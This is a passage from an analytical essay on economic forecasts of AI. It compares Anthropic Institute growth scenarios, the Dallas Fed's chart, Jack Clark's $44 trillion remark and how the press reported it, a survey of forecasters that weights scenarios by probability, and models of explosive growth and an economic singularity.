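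Robotics and stronger research feedback would push growth above the extreme scenario, while a catastrophe or a financial crisis would push it far below the modest one. The three scenarios therefore don't cover the full range of possible futures, though names like "modest" and "extreme" can give the impression that they do.

The extreme result depends heavily on the supply of capital. The model places no limit on how much the economy can invest in a year. The capital stock starts at 3.5 times annual GDP and loses 5 percent of its value each year. For it to reach 56 percent above its normal path by 2030, investment would have to average roughly three quarters of GDP from mid-2026 onwards, compared with about a quarter in the model's economy without AI. Some of the money could come from abroad, and the authors point out that firms can build computing capacity in a year or two. They acknowledge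 that they assume more capital than five years of saving at historical rates would supply.

Korinek and colleagues reran the extreme scenario with different assumptions about capital. The GDP gain falls from 32.4 to 21.3 percent when capital is much harder to obtain, and rises to 43.3 percent when it is available without limit at an unchanged return. So the headline figure also depends on a large assumption about investment that is not among the five inputs.

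The publisher also has a financial interest in the subject, because the Anthropic Institute belongs to a company that sells AI. The institute's model takes some of its starting data from that company's products. There is little sign of a slant in the numbers. The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's estimate, and the starting gain per task is about a quarter of what Anthropic's researchers had estimated from conversations with Claude. The choice of scenarios is more open to question, because none of the three includes serious harm from AI beyond lost jobs and wages, though the paper lists catastrophic risk among its omissions.

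### The Dallas Fed's chart

In June 2025, the central bank economists Wynne and Derr published a chart of American GDP per person from 1870 to 2024, with four lines extending to 2050, in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*. The first line continues the historical trend of 1.9 percent growth a year. The second adds 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for ten years. The third shows a "benign" singularity, in which machines learn to produce everything and scarcity ends. The fourth shows hostile machines causing human extinction.

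Unlike the Anthropic Institute's scenarios, the two extreme lines do not come from a model, and Wynne and Derr label them hypothetical. They see little empirical evidence for giving either line much weight and consider the 0.3-point boost more reasonable. That boost would raise GDP per person by about 3 percent, or a few thousand dollars in 2050.

Their reasoning has two weaknesses. Evidence about the economic effects of superintelligence would be scarce before it arrived, whether or not it was coming, so the lack of evidence is a poor guide to the odds. They also apply the standard unevenly. The 0.3-point figure is the bottom of a Goldman Sachs range that runs to 3 points, and they do not explain why they prefer it to the bank's central estimate of 1.5 points, which would make GDP per person about 16 percent higher after a decade.

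"Not much weight" is also a probability, but a vague one that could mean one chance in 20 or one in 10,000. Those two readings would justify very different policies for a scenario that ends in extinction. The chart is still useful because it puts ordinary and extreme futures on one scale, so readers can see that the usual argument over a few tenths of a percentage point is small compared with the futures that economists tend to set aside.

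### Budgets need a number

A budget office cannot use a set of scenarios in place of a forecast. According to the Indian newspaper Financial Express, the Anthropic model puts American GDP in 2030 at $34.1 trillion in the modest scenario, $36.3 trillion in the substantial and $44.4 trillion in the extreme, all in 2025 prices. If the government collected 17 percent of GDP in tax, its revenue that year would be about $1.75 trillion higher in the extreme scenario than in the modest one. The Treasury has to decide how much to borrow, and the paper gives it no basis for choosing among the three. Even a small chance of the extreme scenario would noticeably raise an average forecast, but the paper does not give a probability for it.

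Because the paper gives no probabilities, readers are left to infer them from the layout. Many will settle on the middle scenario, although nothing in the paper makes it the most likely. Its position depends on which other scenarios the authors included. If they had dropped the modest scenario and added one with capable robots, the extreme scenario would be in the middle.

Scenarios therefore help with cheap preparations that need only a rough lower bound on the probability, and with finding rules that would fail under extreme conditions. They help much less when preparing for one future is expensive and would do damage in another. For example, cutting taxes now in the expectation that AI will bring in far more revenue by 2030 would be affordable in the extreme scenario if taxes on capital captured the gain, but ruinous in the modest one.

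### The $44 trillion figure

The other danger is that people will mistake a scenario for a forecast. On 17 October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the Per Jacobsson Lecture at the annual meetings of the IMF and World Bank in Bangkok. According to the text in his newsletter, *Import AI 477* (Clark 2026), he told an audience of economists and finance officials that the singularity had begun. By this he meant a period in which AI speeds up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up. Clark acknowledges in the newsletter that he both narrates AI's progress and helps to drive it.

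Financial Express quoted Clark as saying in the lecture that one of Anthropic's economic models put American output as high as $44 trillion in 2030, provided that AI spreads through the economy over the next year. He admitted that the figure sounded outlandish. The Brazilian news site TNOnline reported in *Cofundador da Anthropic diz que PIB dos EUA pode atingir US$ 44* that he said Anthropic's economists had simulated several scenarios, and that this one depended on AI completing a wide range of tasks by itself. Asianet Newsable, in *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion*, called the scenario extreme and "singularity-esque".

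Clark had therefore stated conditions, though looser ones than the model's. In the extreme scenario, AI use on suitable tasks has to rise from 10 to 60 percent of cases within three and a half years. AI also has to do nine tenths of that work without a person, and no new kinds of office work can appear to replace what it takes over.

Clark's explanation of the figure also does not match the model. He said that growth on this scale would require new industries and inventions, but almost all of the growth in the model comes from automating work that people already do and building the machines to do it. New ideas account for less than one of the 32 percentage points. The calculation therefore does not support Clark's larger claim that AI-driven science will transform the economy. Including such science might produce even faster growth, but Korinek and colleagues did not model it.

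Press reports left out some of the conditions. The headline in the Pakistani newspaper The News, *AI could boost US GDP to $44 trillion by 2030*, attributed the figure to what an "Anthropic model forecasts", and the article said that output could "nearly double". A rise from about $30 trillion to $44 trillion is less than 50 percent, and under the model's assumptions about $3 trillion of it would happen without AI. A Reuters report, carried by the news site Report as *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026), kept the phrase "under certain conditions" but still called the result a forecast. Financial Express said that the result was not a prediction and gave all three scenarios.

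Korinek and colleagues had already addressed this misreading in their introduction: "The scenarios are not predictions, and we attach no probabilities to them." That makes their intention clear, but it does not help an official who heard the lecture decide how seriously to take $44 trillion. They add only that nobody can rule out any of the three scenarios, which would be true whether a scenario had a 1 percent or a 50 percent chance. They can fairly object that the figure is conditional, but nothing in their paper supports calling it unlikely.

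## The case for weighting every scenario by its probability

A rough lower bound on the probability of very advanced AI can justify a cheap precaution, such as keeping an emergency income scheme ready, but an expensive precaution needs a better estimate. Suppose such AI would cost a country 5 percent of GDP a year, and its government could prevent the loss by spending 1 percent a year on preparations. The spending is worthwhile only if the chance of such AI is above 20 percent.

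The case for probability-weighted forecasts starts from decisions like this one. A forecast meant to guide them should cover every future in proportion to its likelihood. With three scenarios, the calculation is:

expected growth = (chance of A × growth in A) + (chance of B × growth in B) + (chance of C × growth in C)

Leaving a scenario out of a forecast has the same effect as setting its probability to zero, even if the forecaster believes it could happen. A forecaster can avoid this error by stating a condition, such as "2 percent growth if AGI does not arrive", but anyone who uses the forecast must still decide how likely that condition is.

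A government that refuses to spend the 1 percent is acting as if the chance were below 20 percent. Supporters of scenario planning object that any such probability is a guess, but this government has guessed too, without stating its number. Publishing a probability lets critics dispute it and, over many forecasts, check how often its author was right.

The survey by Karger and colleagues is the most detailed attempt so far to collect probabilities for AI scenarios and estimates of growth under each one.

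### Who answered

The researchers ran the survey from mid-October 2025 to the end of February 2026. They approached economists, staff at AI companies, AI policy researchers at American think tanks, members of the American public, and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. The questionnaire took eight hours on average. Experts earned $100 an hour and could win prizes for well-argued answers.

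Of the 4,866 experts the researchers contacted, 147 (3 percent) completed the study. After the researchers removed people who did not meet the entry criteria, 69 economists, 27 AI company staff and 25 policy researchers remained. The paper mostly groups the company staff and policy researchers together as "AI experts". Response rates were much higher among superforecasters (38 of 54) and the public (401 of 1,395).

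The economists who answered were younger and more European than those invited. Of the 69 who answered, 26 percent had more than 20 years of experience, compared with 57 percent of those invited, and 35 percent worked in North America, compared with 55 percent of those invited. Two came from the group of well-known economists that includes Nobel laureates.

Karger and colleagues gave more weight to economists from under-represented continents and levels of experience. The largest weight is 13 times the smallest, and one person's answers carry 6 percent of the total weight. The researchers describe the effect of the weighting on their results as minimal. The economists' unconditional growth forecast stays at 2.5 percent, but their forecast for the late 2040s under rapid AI progress, the survey's best-known figure, falls from 4.0 to 3.5 percent.

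Weighting also cannot correct for differences in economists' interest in AI. An economist willing to spend eight hours forecasting its effects may think differently from one of the same age and continent who declined, and nobody knows in which direction.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI does about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some modern homes, though more slowly than people. In the moderate scenario, AI does nearly all such programming jobs that take up to five days, drafts novels that a mainstream publisher would accept, and drives taxis anywhere a person could. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

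Each respondent imagined a panel of experts looking back from the end of 2030, and gave the probability that each scenario would be the panel's most common choice. The averages were:

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI experts | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

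The AI experts were hardly more confident of rapid progress than the economists. Forecasts varied much more between individuals than between groups. A quarter of the economists gave the slow scenario a probability of less than 17 percent, and another quarter gave it 60 percent or more.

The instructions included an earlier expert panel's forecast that about 22 percent of judges would choose the rapid scenario. This may have pulled some answers towards 22 percent, though the economists' estimates were still well below it.

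These probabilities can change quickly. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a separate group that answers questions every month, about the same scenarios. The panel's median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20 percent chance, compared with 10 percent in the main survey. Part of the difference may come from who answered, but Karger and colleagues also suggest that expectations were rising during the winter. In the example of the government's preparations, raising the probability from 10 to 20 percent is enough to turn the spending from a waste into a break-even choice.

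### Growth in each scenario

Respondents forecast average annual US GDP growth over two five-year periods, both under each scenario and unconditionally. The table shows each group's median.

| Group | Period | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| AI experts | 2025–2029 | 2.3% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 2.5% |
| Superforecasters | 2025–2029 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 3.7% | 2.5% |
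| General public | 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.7% | 3.5% | 2.4% |
| Economists | 2045–2049 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| AI experts | 2045–2049 | 2.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% | 3.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2045–2049 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| General public | 2045–2049 | 2.2% | 3.0% | 4.5% | 3.0% |

The economists' answers fit together well. Weighting their three forecasts for 2025–2029 by their average probabilities gives:

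0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 = 2.47

This is almost exactly the 2.5 percent that they reported. For 2045–2049 the same sum gives 2.59 percent, again close to 2.5.

The match need not have been so close, because the weighting rule holds for means but not for medians, which a small chance of very high growth can leave unchanged. Taking the median across a group adds another distortion, as this example with two equally likely scenarios shows:

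| | Growth in A | Growth in B | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 1% | 9% | 5% |
| Second forecaster | 2% | 4% | 3% |
| Third forecaster | 3% | 5% | 4% |
| Median of the group | 2% | 5% | 4% |

The average of the two scenario medians is 3.5 percent, although the median of the three people's own averages is 4 percent.

The AI experts' scenario medians for growth in 2045–2049 average 3.7 percent, but their unconditional median is only 3.0 percent. A quarter of the experts forecast growth of 10 percent or more in the rapid scenario, and a median may not reflect a small chance of growth that large.

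Without the rapid scenario, the economists' weighted average growth forecast for 2025–2029 falls from 2.47 to 2.33 percent, a difference that would barely matter to a budget office. If they had expected growth of 15.4 percent in that scenario, the figure that Korinek and colleagues calculate for their extreme case, the weighted average would be 4.2 percent.

Readers can replace the economists' probabilities with their own, but the result changes little. Even someone certain of rapid progress would get only 3.3 percent growth from these forecasts, or 3.5 percent for the late 2040s. The figures are low mainly because economists expect very capable AI to raise growth only modestly.

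### Why rapid progress yields only 3.5 percent

Economic growth of 3.5 percent is fairly high by recent standards. According to Karger and colleagues, the last ten-year period in which American growth exceeded that rate was 1992 to 2001. Growth averaged about 4 percent between 1951 and 1973, when the population was growing faster, so with 3.5 percent growth in the 2040s, income per person could rise faster than it did in the post-war boom. But 3.5 percent is modest for a world in which AI has surpassed people at most tasks for 15 years.

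The dates are part of the explanation. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the first growth question covers the years up to the start of 2030. The AI in the rapid scenario does not have to exist until almost a year after that period ends, so the 3.3 percent forecast mostly covers growth in the years leading up to it.

The second question covers only 2045 to 2049, and nobody forecast the 15 years in between. One economist wrote that growth would be fastest while firms were adopting AI and would slow once each industry had adopted it. On that view, a boom could be over by 2045. Growth of 10 percent a year instead of 3 percent for five years in the late 2030s would leave the economy almost 40 percent larger without changing the answer to either question. The projection of a $54.7 trillion economy in 2050 would also leave out such a boom, because the researchers drew a straight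 line between the two growth rates.

The timing also helps explain why the scenarios differ so little in the 2040s. Several respondents expected AI to reach the rapid scenario's abilities by 2050 however far it had advanced by 2030, so for them the scenarios differed mainly in when those abilities arrived.

The economists also gave reasons to expect low growth in any period. The most common was the time firms take to adopt a new technology, which the scenarios don't specify, so each forecaster had to judge it. Others expected trade wars, climate change, ageing and lower immigration to offset some of the gains. Some pointed to the years needed to build power plants, data centres and robot factories, and some doubted that a rich country could sustain 10 percent growth.

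Others doubted that the gains would appear in GDP. If AI makes medical diagnosis very cheap, for example, the measured value of diagnosis may fall even as patients benefit. If the profits go to a few owners, consumers may not have the income to buy everything the economy could produce. Some economists expected many people to stop working, or feared unrest, war or AI catastrophes.

Several of these reasons explain the first period better than the second. Power plants take years to build, but there are 15 years between the rapid scenario and 2045 in which to build them. An ageing population is a much less serious limit when robots can work in any home or factory.

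The survey's forecasts of AI use also suggest that slow adoption is only part of the answer. Under rapid progress, the median economist expected generative AI to assist with 24 percent of American work hours in 2030 and 62 percent in 2050, up from about 3 percent in 2024. The extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues has AI in use for 30 percent of tasks at the start of 2030, not far above the median economist's 24 percent, yet its growth rate is 15.4 percent.

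The two measures of use differ, because an "assisted" hour may save the worker a few minutes or most of the hour. Korinek and colleagues also assume that nine tenths of AI use replaces the worker and that investment rises enormously. Still, the economists in the survey seem to expect people to use AI, but they expect much smaller gains from it.

Economists also expect fewer people to work in the rapid scenario. Their median forecast is that 55 percent of adults would have or seek a job in 2050, compared with 58.3 percent in the unconditional forecast. Labour productivity growth in the late 2040s is 1.5 percentage points higher in the rapid scenario than in the unconditional forecast, while GDP growth is only 1 point higher. A shrinking workforce could explain the difference.

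The economists were much less certain about growth in the rapid scenario than the median forecast alone suggests. For 2045–2049, their typical range was 1.0 to 7.0 percent, with a one-in-ten chance of growth above 7.0 percent. About a quarter of them forecast growth of at least 5 percent in the rapid scenario as early as 2025–2029.

### Do forecasters disagree about AI or about economics?

In his review of published forecasts, Cunningham concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He thought disagreements over adoption, or over how easily AI's output can replace people's, mattered less. Karger and colleagues tested this claim with their survey and reached the opposite conclusion.

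Their method separates the sources of variance, a measure of how widely a set of numbers is spread. Imagine picking a future at random from the economists' forecasts. One first picks a scenario, then an economist, and then a growth rate from the range that this economist considers possible. The result varies for four reasons, each of which accounts for a share of the total:

| Source of variance in economists' GDP forecasts | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 |
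|---|---|---|
| Each person is unsure about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| People disagree about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each person is unsure which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| People disagree about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The last row is about one fiftieth the size of the disagreement about growth within a scenario. It would be large if Cunningham were right about these economists. Most of the variance comes from each economist being very unsure about growth even when told which scenario to assume, not from disagreement between economists.

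A simpler comparison supports the result. The researchers split the economists at the median probability they gave to rapid progress. The half who thought it more likely forecast 2.6 percent growth for 2025–2029, compared with 2.2 percent for the other half, and the two groups' forecasts overlapped heavily. Economists on the monthly panel gave the rapid scenario twice the probability and still forecast 2.5 percent.

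But the 0.3 percent figure depends on something that most of the economists in the survey agree about. In the researchers' formula, disagreement about probabilities contributes this much:

variance of the probabilities × (growth if rapid − growth otherwise)²

The published results imply that the economists expect rapid AI to raise growth by about 1 percentage point on average, since most of them expect only a modest effect. If they had expected 10 points instead, the same disagreement about probabilities would have contributed 100 times as much variance to their growth forecasts.

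Both sides could therefore be right about the people they studied. Cunningham compared published models, which assume anything from the AI of about 2023 to machines that can do every task, and which might converge if they assumed the same AI. The survey gave everyone the same descriptions of AI, and its respondents still disagreed about growth. Cunningham's explanation may still help explain why published forecasts range from 0.07 to 30, but the survey is better evidence of whether economists would expect explosive growth if they came to believe in rapid AI progress, and it suggests that most would not.

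The paper's abstract attributes the disagreement to "the economic effects of highly capable AI systems", but the forecasts only partly support this. About two thirds of the disagreement within scenarios for 2025–2029 is about growth in the slow and moderate scenarios, where recessions, trade policy and immigration matter as much as AI. Economists disagree more about the rapid scenario, where the variance between their forecasts is roughly three times as large, but that scenario contributes less to the total because they consider it unlikely.

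The method also combines the slow and moderate scenarios. If one economist expects slow progress and another expects moderate progress, it counts the resulting difference in their growth forecasts as disagreement about economics. The effect is probably small, because the economists' median forecasts for the two scenarios differ by only 0.6 points. A rough calculation from the spread of their probabilities suggests that the effect accounts for 1 or 2 percent of the variance. That is several times the 0.3 percent attributed to disagreement about AI, but far less than 16.1 percent.

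Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that each scenario combines office work with robotics, so two people who accept the rapid scenario may still imagine different AI. Some of their disagreement about growth would then be about capabilities, as Cunningham argued. The researchers reply that people who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, expecting faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. This makes it less likely that the ambiguity explains most of the 16.1 percent, though it does not show how much it explains.

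### Forecasts that do not add up

Some respondents gave inconsistent answers. Suppose a person gives the rapid scenario a 30 percent chance and thinks growth in it could be anywhere from 0 to 12 percent. An overall forecast of between 2 and 3 percent is then too narrow, whatever the person believes about the other two scenarios. The researchers found such cases by fitting a curve to each person's answers and working out what the slow and moderate scenarios would have to look like. They called these forecasts "incoherent" and left them out of the variance calculation.

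The paper gives inconsistent figures for how many there were. The main text puts the share for economists at 11 to 21 percent, depending on the question, but the appendix lists 7.0 percent for GDP growth in 2025–2029 and 15.6 percent for 2045–2049. The public did much worse, at about 40 percent for both periods.

Karger and colleagues note that the fitted curves may explain some cases. In the others, the respondent's forecast for all futures gave too little weight to the rapid scenario. Weighting every scenario by its probability is supposed to prevent this mistake, but some people made it even though the researchers had just asked them how likely that scenario was. Forecasters who never write down a probability for advanced AI may well make it more often.

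Before analysing the answers, the researchers also invited experts to reconsider any that looked inconsistent or extreme, but told them to keep those that reflected their real beliefs. One automatic check flagged growth forecasts above 30 percent a year, the usual threshold for explosive growth. The revisions, together with the removal of some inconsistent answers, lowered the rapid-scenario forecast for 2025–2029 from 3.5 to 3.3 percent among economists and from 4.0 to 3.7 percent among AI experts. Both reductions are small, but telling people that a forecast looks unusual may make them less willing to give it.

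### Objections to the survey

The survey showed a chart of past growth beside the GDP question. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have kept their forecasts too close to it, and that the sample may not include the people who expect the fastest progress. The monthly panel offers a partial check because it included 51 computer scientists. The computer scientists' median forecast for GDP growth under rapid progress was 5.0 percent for 2025–2029 and 5.5 percent for the late 2040s. These forecasts are well above the economists' but still much closer to them than to 30 percent.

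Some participants doubted whether GDP could describe the futures they had in mind. Karger and colleagues report that several of those with the highest forecasts questioned whether production in space would count as American GDP, or whether the United States would still exist. Others expected a catastrophe. Participants were told to enter −100 percent if economic activity would cease, and one economist entered it as the low end of the range for 2050, with 20 percent as the high end for a world of plenty. The economist added that the numbers became "somewhat meaningless" at that point. Respondents were free to include every future, but the published medians do not show the extreme outcomes some of them included. The median economist's low estimate for the same period was growth of 0.4 percent.

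A reader commenting on the survey's summary thought 14 percent was too low a probability for rapid progress. The reader also argued that economists treat AI as a way to speed up existing work, when its larger effect would come from factories and warehouses designed without human workers in mind. The monthly panel's higher probabilities give the first complaint some support. The second is more important, because raising the probability changes the economists' average very little. If firms redesigned whole industries around AI, the past experience of adoption the economists relied on would be a poor guide to the gains.

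It is also hard to reason carefully about a world one has never taken seriously. In the draft essay *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham (2026) admits that after two years of work on the economics of AI he had never really asked what would happen if computers could do everything people can. Once he did, he concluded that it might happen and that things would then "go bananas".

The economists in the survey had about eight hours for the whole questionnaire, which covered more than a dozen subjects besides GDP. Some may have accepted the rapid scenario as a premise and then forecast growth in an economy much like today's. Others had clearly thought it through and still expected adoption, politics or physical limits to hold growth down. The medians combine both kinds of answer, and the written reasons do not show how common each was.

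## The case for expecting explosive growth

The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed expected growth of about 3.5 percent a year in the late 2040s even if AI surpassed people at most tasks by 2030. Standard growth models give much higher figures once machines can do every task. Economists built these models to explain ordinary growth in rich countries, and the case for explosive growth drops their assumption that an economy cannot get more workers by spending more money. The argument requires only AGI, which matches people at every task, but superintelligence would strengthen it by making each machine worker more productive.

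### When machines can do all the work

Rich countries can keep building machines, but each extra one adds less than the last because someone has to run it. A farm with two workers gains a lot from a second tractor and almost nothing from a tenth. If machines could also drive the tractors, repair them and sell the crop, a farm with ten times the land and machinery could grow ten times the food without hiring anyone. Output would then be proportional to capital, the economy's stock of machines and buildings:

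output = *a* × capital

The number *a* is the value that each dollar of capital produces in a year. Suppose the economy saves a share *s* of its output and spends it on new machines, while a share *d* of the old ones wears out each year. The new machines are worth *s* × *a* × capital. Dividing by capital gives the growth rate of the stock, and therefore of output:

growth = *s* × *a* − *d*

If an economy saves a quarter of its output, each dollar of capital produces a dollar of output a year, and a tenth of the capital wears out each year, then growth is 0.25 × 1 − 0.10 = 0.15, or 15 percent a year. At that rate, the economy doubles about every five years, even without new inventions.

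The growth rate depends heavily on *a*. With the same saving and wear, growth is 2.5 percent if *a* is 0.5, and 30 percent if *a* is 1.6. Nobody can observe *a* for an economy staffed by machines. In the Anthropic Institute's model of today's economy, capital is worth 3.5 times annual output, which implies an *a* of 0.29, and 5 percent of capital wears out each year. If *a* stayed at 0.29, growth would be only about 2 percent. Full automation therefore makes very fast growth possible but doesn't guarantee it. For growth to be that fast, either machine workers must be cheap compared with what they produce, or people must save much more.

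In Korinek and Suh's baseline scenario, the 18 percent growth rate comes mainly from a high saving rate. They set *a*, the yearly output of a unit of capital after full automation, at 0.5, and assume that 10 percent of capital wears out each year. If households saved a quarter of output, growth would be only 2.5 percent. But households in the model choose how much to save, and automation raises the return on saving. At the start, an extra unit of capital adds about 0.16 units of output a year because workers are scarce. After full automation, it adds 0.5. Households respond by saving 56 percent of output, which gives a growth rate of 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.10 = 0.18.

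Real households might not respond so strongly. Korinek and Suh's model includes a parameter for how much people dislike uneven consumption over time, and raising it from their value of 2 to 3 would cut growth to 12 percent. But saving could rise without anyone becoming more patient, because automation would move income from workers to owners of capital, who tend to save more of their income.

Wages in the baseline scenario rise slightly for some years and then collapse before automation is complete. As machines take over tasks, displaced workers crowd into the remaining ones until labour is no longer scarce. A worker then earns only what it costs to have a machine do the same work, a little over a third of the starting wage. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In another scenario, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of tasks that only people can do,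 and wages start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

The other route to fast growth is cheap machine workers. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, estimated that computing hardware able to match a human brain costs about $15,000. In their model, which has no technical progress at all, growth exceeds 30 percent a year if:

cost of an AI worker < $150,000 × *s*^(10/7)

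If an AI worker costs $15,000, a saving rate of 20 percent is enough for explosive growth, and Western countries have often saved that much. But the brain may do ten times as much computation as this estimate assumes. An AI worker would then cost $150,000, and no possible saving rate would be high enough. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that hardware prices halve roughly every two and a half years, so the same computer would cost one-sixteenth as much after a decade.

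Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation also assumes software as efficient as the brain and leaves out robots. They estimate that an industrial welding robot costs about $100,000. If every AI worker needed one, the formula would require the economy to save 83 percent of its output. The argument is therefore much stronger for office work than for physical work, yet the model requires AI to replace both. Mass production would probably make robots cheaper, but they do not estimate by how much.

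### When machines also do the research

Building more machines brings fast but steady growth. Research can make growth accelerate, because a good idea, unlike a machine, is useful in every factory at once. A better robot design raises *a* for the whole economy, and a larger economy can pay for more research.

Economists usually describe research with an equation like this one:

new ideas per year = *c* × *R*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *φ*)

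*R* is research effort, *A* is the stock of ideas, and *c* is a constant. The exponent *λ* (lambda) is below 1 if researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent *φ* (phi) is above 0 if ideas get harder to find as the stock grows. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of ideas, *c* × *R*^*λ* ÷ *A*^*φ*.

If research effort doubles and stays at the higher level, the stock of ideas grows faster at first, but each discovery makes the next one harder. The growth rate returns to its old value once the stock is 2^(*λ*/*φ*) times as large as it would otherwise have been. For the American economy, Nicholas Bloom and co-authors estimated *λ*/*φ* at about 0.32, so doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25 percent.

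That small return helps explain why growth does not accelerate today. If a country doubles its capital and its research effort but has the same number of workers, the extra capital multiplies output by about 2^0.4 and the extra ideas by 2^0.32. Output rises by about 65 percent, which is too little to double the inputs again at the same pace. If machines do all the work, doubling the capital doubles output by itself, and the extra ideas raise it by a further 25 percent. Output is then 2.5 times as large, which is more than enough to double the inputs again at the same pace. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* gives the general test that progress speeds up only if doubling the inputs more than doubles the output.

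Explosive growth does not require machines to replace every input to production. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth still accelerates if capital's exponent in the production function, which is 0.4 in today's economy and 1 with full automation, is above 0.68. Land, energy and other inputs that people cannot produce could therefore have a combined exponent of almost a third without preventing this acceleration.

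Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, distinguish two kinds of economic singularity. If machines do all the production but ideas still accumulate at an ordinary pace, the growth rate keeps rising but never becomes infinite. For example, if new ideas raised productivity by 1 percent a year, annual growth of 15 percent would rise to 18 percent after ten years and 40 percent after 70. If machines also do the research, output can become infinite by a definite date.

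### Why output reaches infinity on a definite date

In the simplest case, output is proportional to the stock of ideas and the growth rate *g* rises with that stock:

*g* = starting growth rate × *A*^*ε*

*A* starts at 1, and *ε* (epsilon) measures how strongly ideas speed up growth. If *ε* is 0.5, quadrupling the number of ideas doubles the growth rate.

Since *A* grows at the rate *g*, the growth rate itself grows at *ε* × *g*, so it rises by *ε* × *g*² a year. A small rise in *g* lowers 1/*g* by that rise divided by *g*². So 1/*g* falls by exactly *ε* every year, whatever the growth rate is. It reaches zero, where growth is infinite, after:

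years to infinity = 1 ÷ (*ε* × starting growth rate)

With *ε* = 0.5 and starting growth of 5 percent, that is 1 ÷ 0.025, or 40 years.

| Year | 1/*g* | Growth rate | Size of the economy (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5% | 1 |
| 20 | 10 | 10% | 4 |
| 30 | 5 | 20% | 16 |
| 35 | 2.5 | 40% | 64 |
| 38 | 1 | 100% | 400 |
| 40 | 0 | Infinite | Infinite |

The first doubling takes almost 12 years, the second just over eight and the third just under six. Each takes about 29 percent less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 40 years. An observer in the twentieth year would see 10 percent growth and might reasonably expect the economy to double every seven years from then on.

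If ideas get harder to find, *ε* is smaller, but 1/*g* still falls to zero. With Bloom's estimate for the United States, *ε* is at most about a quarter. An economy already growing 15 percent a year because of automation would then take at least about 27 years to reach infinite output.

A real economy cannot produce infinite output, so the equation must fail before that date. Energy use gives a rough idea of when. According to Epoch AI's documentation for its growth model GATE, people use about 5 × 10^20 joules a year, and the Earth's whole energy budget is about 10,000 times that. If energy use grew in line with output at 30 percent a year, it would reach 1 percent of the Earth's budget after about 18 years and all of it after 35. Heat would become a serious problem well before then. Growth would therefore speed up, peak and fall back as physical limits began to matter. Even without gains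 in energy efficiency, explosive growth could last more than a decade before reaching those limits.

Scarce materials would also slow growth gradually. In one version of Korinek and Suh's model, minerals or land in fixed supply account for 10 percent of production. Growth eventually ends because the return on new machines falls too low, but the capital stock has to grow about a thousandfold before output per machine falls by half.

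### How much automation a singularity needs

Korinek and Suh also worked out when partial automation is enough for infinite output in finite time, building on Aghion and colleagues. In this version of the model, an economy can always make up for a shortage in one task by doing more of another. The condition is:

automated share of research ÷ (human share of production × *φ*) > 1

Bloom's estimate implies that *φ* is about 3.1 if no research is duplicated. If AI does all research but people still account for 60 percent of production, roughly as they do now, the left side is 1 ÷ (0.6 × 3.1), or about 0.54, so there is no singularity. If machines do the same share of both research and production, a singularity requires that share to exceed about 76 percent.

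A review by Trammell and Korinek, revised in September 2025, reaches a similar conclusion from a wider set of models. They find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically by itself, while automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone. Wages could rise or fall, depending partly on how much natural resources matter.

The 76 percent threshold is sensitive to how well one task can replace another. If people still do some tasks that nothing can replace, those tasks could limit growth even with far more automation.

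The models also assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up discovery by the same proportion however many there already are. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this implausible, because researchers can work in parallel only on separate tasks, and someone has to combine their results. A thousand times as many AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for the same experiment to finish. The article still concludes that automated research would probably cause a technological explosion, but later than the usual calculations suggest.

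### Starting with AI research

Returns to research are low across the whole economy, but AI companies are automating their own field first, where returns have been much higher. Epoch AI's central estimate is that each doubling of chip research has produced about five doublings in computing power per dollar, compared with a third of a doubling for American productivity overall. A singularity driven by chip research would therefore need much less automation than one driven by research in the average industry.

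*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research fields that help one another. For example, better chips speed up software research, and better software can help design chips. Growth also finances research in every field. Growth explodes if these two sources of feedback together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simulation matched to recent AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere bring a singularity within six years.

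With this result, the case for explosive growth depends less on robots, because the process can begin while people still do 95 percent of the work outside software. The result is also less certain than the six-year figure makes it look. The authors call the simulation simple, and it extrapolates from a short period of unusually fast AI progress to conditions nobody has observed. Davidson and colleagues report that bottlenecks do not change the result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough, but whether it will is one of the main points in dispute.

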